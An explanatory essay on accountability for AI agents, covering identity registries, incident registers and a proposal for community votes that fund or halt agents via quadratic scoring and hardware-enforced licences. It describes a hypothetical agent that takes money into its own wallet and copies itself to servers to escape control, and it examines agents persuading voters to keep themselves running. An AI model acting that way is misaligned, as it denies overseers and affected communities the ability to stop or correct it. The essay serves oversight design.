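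The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 and made agent identity one of its main research priorities. Its concept paper describes how organisations could adapt their existing systems for managing identity and permissions to cover agents. The paper is an early step that proposes work but does not set a standard. NIST's standards are usually voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

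Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, was the first government framework specifically for agents, according to Srinivasan. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can do before they deploy it, and to make specific people accountable for it. It too is voluntary. In June, Srinivasan thought that most of the tools already existed and that the main thing missing was a legal requirement to use them.

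The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, launched the Agent Name Service as a project on 10 November. Lopez compares it to the domain name system, which, along with security certificates, helps people check who is behind a website. X could use a service like this to find out who runs Y's agent. But if Y calls an agent from a company that has not registered, X cannot trace the action past Y.

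### Agents with no known owner

The operator of MJ Rathbun stayed anonymous, but somebody was paying for the agent and could switch it off. Lopez worries about an agent that nobody controls. In Lopez's hypothetical example, an agent called Lucy starts on a teenager's laptop or in a lab, and it has web access, an email account and some cryptocurrency. It then moves money to a wallet that only it controls and copies itself to a rented server. Nobody has documented such an agent, but Lopez thinks current technology makes one possible.

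Even Lucy would depend on identifiable companies, such as those that own the server and supply the electricity. A court could order the hosting company to shut the server down, but by then Lucy might have copies in several countries. Compensating anyone Lucy had harmed would be harder, because the hosting company may have had no reason to suspect its customer.

Lopez argues for a credit system for AI, and rejects both destroying such agents on sight and waiting until somebody settles whether they are conscious. A credit record for agents would presumably work like a person's credit history. Server companies, payment services and websites would report how an agent had behaved, and others would check the record before dealing with the agent. An agent trying to keep running would then have a reason to pay its bills and follow the rules, even if no human could answer for it.

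The one advantage of a credit record is that a website could judge an agent without knowing who owns it. But a new identity would erase a bad record, just as it would reset the software library's rising penalties. Limiting newcomers' access would help, though a patient operator could still build up good records for hundreds of agents and then misuse them all at once. The records would also contain mistakes, as TransUnion's did when it flagged thousands of innocent people as possible terrorists. And a credit record would provide no money for Daniel's hospital bill unless the agent also had to leave a deposit.

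For now, hidden owners are a much more common problem than missing ones. Requiring server companies to know who their customers are would help with both.

### What identification would cost

People have good reasons to act anonymously. In 1995 the US Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not punish Margaret McIntyre for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. Someone who uses an agent to criticize a powerful local employer may have as much to fear as she did. But an agent can publish thousands of accusations in a night, so the people it accuses have a stronger claim to some way of reaching its operator than people criticized in a leaflet do.

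A website can often protect itself without learning the operator's name. Wikipedia's editors needed to know that TomWikiAssist was an agent and that somebody would answer for it, and they were uneasy when it named that person. A registrar could check an operator's identity, keep it confidential and give the agent a number. Websites would see the number, and the registrar would forward complaints to the operator. The registrar would reveal the name only if a judge found good evidence of harm. Many American courts already require evidence of a real claim before they order a website to identify an anonymous commenter who is being sued.

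The registrar would hold a list that hackers and hostile governments would want. Several registrars in different countries would reduce that risk, but some operators would choose the least careful one. If a person's agent had the same number everywhere, companies could also follow it from site to site. The registrar could issue a different number for each site, so that only the registrar could link the numbers.

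Handover records create a privacy problem. In Daniel's case, three companies would hold notes on who is away from home, and perhaps on who is having dialysis. The companies could delete the text after a fixed period and keep only a fingerprint of each message, a short code calculated from its contents. A fingerprint can show whether a copy that turns up later is genuine, but it cannot restore a message that everyone has deleted, so the period has to be long enough for an injured person to find a lawyer.

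The cost of identity checks and record-keeping falls most heavily on small operators. If it were $3,000 a year, a company whose agent does a million tasks would pay 0.3 cents per task, while a hobbyist whose agent does 500 would pay $6. It makes more sense to base the duties on what an agent can do than to exempt small operators, because MJ Rathbun's operator was apparently one person. An agent that posts, spends money or contacts strangers would need to be registered, while one that only reads public pages might not.

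Hobbyists could also get an identifier from the company that supplies their model or server, which usually has their payment details. This would not cover people who run a downloaded model on their own computer. Websites would have to decide whether to admit these people's agents, perhaps at a slower rate or for fewer tasks.

### What a community would need to see

A court looks into one injury, often years later, and can order companies to hand over everything relevant. Daniel's neighbours need less information, but sooner. On Friday they would want to know that an agent plans to turn off the water, and which person they can ring to stop it. Afterwards they would want to know whether this had happened before and what the companies had changed. Full logs would be of little use to most of them and would reveal private information, such as when the people next door are on holiday.

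The property manager could put most of this on one page: which agents work on the building, who is responsible for each, what they may do without approval, and every mistake so far. But the manager has an interest in keeping the list of mistakes short, so someone the residents trust should be able to check the page against the complete records, under a duty of confidentiality. Outside scrutiny can help even before the outsider reads anything. Anthropic found its fourth incident while preparing to show transcripts to METR.

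Residents of one building, or editors of one website, also cannot tell whether an agent is causing the same trouble elsewhere. One strange tip to a police department looks like spam, but someone who could see that 40 departments had each received one on the same night would suspect an agent. Communities therefore need a shared register of incidents that accepts reports from the people affected as well as from companies.

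Such a register would not have to name the victims. Anthropic's October report did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Each entry could list the developer, the kind of harm, and the dates when the agent acted, when somebody noticed and when the affected people found out. Families of murder victims in Philadelphia could then learn how many false tips agents had sent to police that year, whichever company's models wrote them.

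## Could a community hold the switch?

A register of incidents would show a community what agents had done, but the companies running the agents would still decide whether to keep them running. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes giving that decision to the people an agent affects. They would pay to support or oppose the agent, and the result would determine whether it received computing power for a fixed period. The agent would stop at the end of that period unless they had renewed its permission.

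An agent would therefore stop by default if nobody cared enough to support it, whereas Oakland's older surveillance equipment stays in use until the council votes on it.

The proposal is a mathematical model with proofs but no experiment, and nobody is known to have tried it on a working agent. It covers only who may run an agent, for how long and on what scale, not how to train one to have good aims.

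### How payments become a score

The scoring rule comes from quadratic funding. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) proposed this method for things that benefit many people but that each person would rather let others pay for. Suppose nine neighbours want a street lamp. The project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of their donations. If all nine give $1, it gets 9² = $81, of which $72 comes from a fund that a government or donor provides. If one neighbour gives $9 and the others give nothing, it gets only $9. Gitcoin Grants, an example given in *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026), uses this method to fund public goods.

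Chandra and colleagues use the formula to keep score, without the fund. If the people on one side pay c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, that side's score is

S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

The exhausted volunteers who maintain the software library are considering an agent to fix bugs. Five developers pay $4 each to support it. The square root of each payment is 2, so the roots add up to 10, and squaring that sum gives the supporters a score of 100. A clinic manager, who fears that a bug could move all her appointments by an hour, pays $36 to oppose it. The square root of her payment is 6, so the opposition scores 36. She has paid more than the developers' combined $20, but they win because there are more of them.

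### When the agent runs

The agent may run if three conditions hold. Safety evaluators must have certified it, the supporters' score must reach a minimum, and that score must exceed the opposition's by a set margin. In symbols, the decision D is 1 (run) if

Safe = 1, S⁺ ≥ H⁰ and S⁺ − S⁻ ≥ κ

and 0 (don't run) otherwise. The margin κ is higher for an agent that is off than for one that is already running, so that small changes in opinion don't keep switching it on and off.

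Suppose the start margin is 50, the halt margin is 20 and the minimum support is 60. The library's agent has a net score of 100 − 36 = 64, so it starts. In the next period everyone pays the same amount again, and a second objector adds $9. Opposition rises to (6 + 3)² = 81 and the net score falls to 19, so the agent stops. To start again, it will need a net score of 50.

If the clinic manager had posed as nine people paying $4 each, her $36 would have scored (9 × 2)² = 324, and the agent would never have started. Splitting a payment equally among n names multiplies its score by n.

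The minimum support is meant to stop a small group from approving an agent when hardly anyone objects. It is a weak safeguard, because one rich supporter who pays $100 scores 100, the same as the five developers. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) suggests a better rule for online organisations, which is to also require yes votes from a fixed number of verified people.

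If the agent may run, its computing budget is

β = D × min(Γ, ρ(S⁺ − S⁻, μ))

The function ρ converts net support into computing power, and μ is a subsidy that increases how much computing power an agent gets for the same support. If each point of net support gives the agent an hour of running time, a score of 64 gives it 64 hours. But if the safety ceiling Γ is 60 hours, the agent gets only 60, however much support it has. A community can therefore refuse an agent that the evaluators consider safe, but it can't admit one they consider dangerous. Chandra and colleagues don't specify who the evaluators are.

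| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I, P, N | Everyone with a say; those who would gain from the agent; those it would harm |
| θᵢ | What it is worth to person i for the agent to run (negative if it harms them) |
| εᵢ | How far person i's confidence that the agent will behave acceptably exceeds 50% |
| eᵢ | How much person i has to spend |
| g, T | The period; its deadline for payments |
| xᵢ, zᵢ, cᵢ | Person i's payment in support; in opposition; in total |
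| S⁺, S⁻ | The supporters' score; the opposition's score |
| H⁰ | Minimum support |
| κ_start, κ_halt | Net score needed to start; to keep running |
| Safe, D | Whether evaluators have certified the agent; whether it may run (1 for yes, 0 for no) |
| β, Γ | Computing budget; the ceiling on it |
| ρ, μ | Rule that turns net support into computing power; subsidy |
| h⁰ | The least computing power with which the agent can work |
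| L | The licence |
| rᵢ, bᵢ | Securities that record how early person i paid; the bonus they earn if the agent doesn't run |
| νᵢ | Reward for forecasting well how the agent will behave |
| V_hard, V_soft | Checks that hardware can make; judgements that people must make |
| H̄ | 1 if a finding of harm survives any challenge, otherwise 0 |
| Λ, λⱼ | The operator's bond; the share that goes to harmed person j |

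### A licence that runs out

After a vote in the agent's favour, whoever runs the system signs a digital licence that states the model, its budget, its dates and any other rules. The budget has to be in something a chip can count, such as running time or calls to outside tools. Even without an internet connection, the chip running the agent can check the signature, count what the agent uses, and stop when the budget or the time runs out. Prototypes of such chips exist, and with them the community would not have to rely on the operator to obey.

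Restricting an agent's computing power is a crude way to limit harm. The false accusation against Elena, the roofer, would have used about as much computing power as a true one. The operator could also move the agent to ordinary chips that don't require a licence, unless a law or contract prevented this. Chandra and colleagues think a regulator might require the system, much as medical trials have data monitoring boards, or a cooperative might choose it for its own agent. They don't expect companies to adopt it as a product feature.

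The licence is also slow. Scores count only at the deadline, so people who discover a serious fault on Monday may have to wait until the licence expires on Friday. Shorter periods would help, but people would have to vote more often. Chandra and colleagues want a halt to be a pause for review, not an instant kill switch, which somebody could abuse. For a software library, paid reviewers who can pause the agent could cover the days between votes.

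Whoever holds the key that signs the licences can ignore the vote. Chandra and colleagues accept this, and suggest dividing the key among community representatives or giving it to a regulator or an independent custodian. If any three of five holders could sign, and each had an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance of a corrupt majority would be about 0.9%. That calculation fails if the operator chooses all five holders, because their chances of being corrupt are then no longer independent.

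### Who pays when something goes wrong?

The system holds everyone's payments until the deadline. If the agent doesn't run, people get their money back, plus a bonus that is larger for those who paid early. If it does run, everyone's money, including that of people who opposed it, pays for its computing power and oversight. The clinic manager would then lose $36 and help fund the agent she wanted to stop. Without this seemingly harsh rule, anyone with enough cash could oppose every agent at no cost.

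The operator must also deposit a liability bond. If the agent runs and a finding of harm survives any challenge, the operator forfeits the bond to the harmed objectors. Suppose the bond is $100,000 and two objectors have lost $150,000 and $50,000. If they share the bond in proportion to their losses, they get $75,000 and $25,000.

Only people who paid to oppose the agent can claim, so the man whose airline seat an agent cancelled would get nothing. A token payment is enough, because their share depends on the harm, but people have to know about the vote.

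An operator that posts the bond and keeps to its licence owes no more than the bond's amount, while one that breaks the terms faces unlimited liability. This cap is meant to persuade companies to let outsiders stop their agents, but victims pay for it. An agent with a 5% chance of causing $3 million of harm would cost its operator $150,000 on average without the cap and $5,000 with it. The victims would bear the other $145,000. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the cap attracts companies only if the law outside the scheme is strict. A fairer version would apply the cap only to claims from people who had a real chance to vote.

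Paying out the bond depends on human judgement. A chip can attest which model ran, how much computing power it used and whether it stayed within its approved tools, but auditors or a court-like body would have to decide whether a cancelled visit harmed anybody. Either side could challenge the finding and appeal. People who forecast the agent's behaviour would be rewarded on the same basis, or by comparison with other people's forecasts where nobody could establish the outcome. Chandra and colleagues say that the people who judge harm must be trustworthy, and that the system suits only agents whose results such people can assess.

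### Which agents would suit?

Chandra and colleagues rate eight kinds of agent on five conditions.

| Agent | Known community | Reversible effects | Impact grows with computing | People disagree about it | Results can be checked | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocates city or power grid resources | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Manages an online organisation's funds or rules | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
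| Runs shared scientific computing or an automated lab | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Strong |
| Maintains shared software | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Controls environmental systems or infrastructure | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Medium |
| Moderates a community's content | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Medium |
| Delivers public services | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Medium |
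| Works for a member-owned business | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Medium |

These ratings are judgements, and some are generous. For example, a grid agent that cuts the power to a home dialysis machine may cause irreversible harm.

Consumer chatbots are unsuitable for community control because no definable community could vote on them, their worst possible harms are catastrophic, and harm doesn't rise and fall with computing power. Weapons are unsuitable because nobody can undo a death, so a vote is the wrong way to decide whether to use them. Chandra and colleagues also exclude personal assistants because each serves only one person. But an assistant also deals with other people on its user's behalf. These are the bystanders who most need protection, and this system leaves them out.

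### A few people with a lot to lose

If 100 people pay $1 each to support an agent, they score (100 × 1)² = 10,000. Ten people who oppose it must pay $100 each, or $1,000 in total, to reach the same score, (10 × 10)² = 10,000. To match a larger group, a group one-tenth the size has to pay 100 times as much per person.

This rule works well if everyone has a similar amount at stake, because it stops a few rich people from outvoting everyone else. It is much less fair to a small group who would suffer badly. Suppose 1,000 residents pay $1 each to support an agent that schedules home care, because they expect it to lower their taxes. The 40 clients who might spend the morning stuck in bed would have to pay $625 each to match them. If they have the money, the clients are still better off than in an ordinary majority vote, which they would lose however strongly they felt.

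Buterin and colleagues assume that society has already distributed basic resources fairly by other means. Chandra and colleagues admit that what people will pay does not measure their welfare, and that the formula only partly corrects for wealth. They also assume that someone has already decided who may vote, which is known as the boundary problem, and warn that low turnout would weaken the result's legitimacy.

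A city could give every voter the same number of credits instead of asking for money. If voters had only one agent to vote on, though, most would spend all their credits on it, and the result would be a headcount. Credits show how strongly people feel only if voters can divide them among several decisions. The city or the operator would also have to pay for electricity, since credits can't cover it.

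Neither money nor credits would guarantee the clients a morning visit. The city should make that guarantee a condition of running the agent, and one that no vote could remove.

### One person, many names

The score is meaningless unless each voter is a different person, and Chandra and colleagues assume that some outside system ensures this. Without one, a person could gain influence by voting from many accounts, as Bennett and colleagues show. They recalculated 50 past votes at online organisations whose members vote with digital tokens, counting each account's votes as the square root of its tokens. At one organisation, Uniswap, matching everyone else's votes would cost about $300 million if each token carried one vote. Under the square-root rule, an attacker who spread tokens over many accounts could do it for about $75,000. Charging a fee for each account would make this more expensive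 but wouldn't solve the problem.

Bennett and colleagues conclude that checking for real people is necessary but not sufficient. The checks can invade privacy and shut out people who can't or won't enrol, and an attacker can buy other people's credentials. Companies already sell such checks. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that one of them, World, has launched tools for banks.

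*Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes a system based on government identity documents, but acknowledges that it would exclude residents of some countries and anyone without a suitable device, and that a state could cut off a person it disliked. People could also hand their verified accounts to AI agents. The paper cites a marketplace where agents hire people for tasks that include credential fraud, at a median price of $25. At that price, the clinic manager's eight extra names would cost $200.

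Bribery would remain possible even if every voter were real. *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024) makes this point about Gitcoin, which checks its users' accounts. An operator who secretly gave 100 people $1 each to support its agent would buy a score of 10,000 for $100. Buterin and colleagues point out that members of such a group have a reason to keep the money for themselves. But in Chandra and colleagues' model everyone can see who has paid what, so the operator could check whether they had. A public record would also show a home-care provider which of its clients had opposed the agent. Keeping individual payments secret only until the deadline would not be enough, so they should probably stay secret permanently.

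### What the proofs establish

Chandra and colleagues prove that people the agent would harm never have a reason to pay for the side they disagree with. The same is true of supporters only if their payment and refund bonus together are no more than the agent is worth to them. Suppose the agent is worth $10 to a developer who pays $4. She gains $6 if it runs, so she would prefer that it didn't run if that earned her a $7 bonus. They also prove that paying early is never worse than waiting, provided others don't change their payments in response.

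The main theorem concerns the effective number of people on each side, which is the side's score divided by the money it paid. This is 100 ÷ 20 = 5 for the five developers and 36 ÷ 36 = 1 for the clinic manager. When people on a side pay unequal amounts, the effective number is lower than the actual number. The side that paid less outscores the other if its advantage in effective numbers exceeds its disadvantage in money. The developers outscore the clinic manager because their effective number is five times as large, while the manager paid only 1.8 times as much. The agent runs if the supporters' lead also clears the margin and their score reaches the minimum.

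The theorem assumes that everyone knows what the agent is worth to everyone else, and that opponents can organise well enough to pay up to their limits together. The analysis also sets aside the outcome in which everybody waits for someone else to pay. These are demanding assumptions, though Chandra and colleagues say that earlier work on such schemes makes similar ones. A more serious problem is that each person's limit depends on what the outcome is worth to them rather than what they can afford, so the theorem does not cover a pensioner who desperately wants to stop the agent but has only $10 to spare.

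### An agent that campaigns for itself

Chandra and colleagues call manipulation the central open problem. Unlike a bridge, an agent can lobby the people deciding whether to fund it. It can talk to its voters, create fake grassroots support, or behave well only until it has a good reputation. They would call the system robust if shifting people's opinions by up to some amount δ never changed the result, but they have not shown that it meets this standard.

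When a vote is close, a very small shift is enough to change the result. The library's agent stopped with a net score of 19, one point short of what it needed to keep running. If one developer had paid 21 cents more, the supporters would have scored just over 101, and the agent would have kept running.

AI can persuade people to give up that much. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated their agreement again. The AI moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters.

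In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to a professional canvasser raised the average donation by about 7p, and talking to the AI raised it by 21p. Giving away a small bonus is easier than paying from your own pocket every month, but it is closer to this kind of vote than answering a survey is.

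The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and people were bad at telling which claims were false.

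Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. An agent facing a monthly vote would still have plenty of time to benefit from the effect before it faded.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, got a much more reassuring result. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a custom chatbot and gave them four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The rest used an ordinary version, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

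Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to changes of 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, and the 1-point change was too small to distinguish from chance. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the message, and those with more opportunities to encounter it were no more persuaded. People in the covert group also found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

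Velez and colleagues used a deliberately restrained instruction on one political issue, with people who knew they were in a study. A company that tried harder might do better, though users would be more likely to notice.

The two studies are consistent. AI is very persuasive when people sit down to discuss a subject with it, but has little effect when it mentions the subject in passing. A vote on a home-care agent could easily lead to sit-down discussions, because the agent messages its clients every day and they might well ask it about the vote. But a client who has spent a morning stuck in bed knows more about the agent than most people know about basic income, and may be harder to persuade. Neither study tested an agent arguing to be kept running.

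Chandra and colleagues suggest basing compensation on verified harm rather than popularity, keeping the people who run the agent away from the vote, and pausing for review before a halt. They say these measures limit manipulation but don't solve it. A community could also forbid the agent to discuss the vote. Velez and colleagues note that even covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so auditors could detect it by sending test messages. Those messages wouldn't catch an agent that behaved better before each deadline, but unannounced checks throughout the period would help. They also wouldn't catch an operator who used a second agent to campaign, so a ban on AI campaigning by the operator would help too.

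A community could test the vote without any special chips. Users of several software libraries could each receive 100 credits a month to spend for or against the libraries' agents, and the site that hosts the code could suspend the account of any agent that lost. Researchers could randomly choose half the users to talk to an agent before voting, and compare their votes with everyone else's. The comparison would directly measure how far an agent can sway the people voting on it. The worst result would be some bad code that a maintainer could remove.
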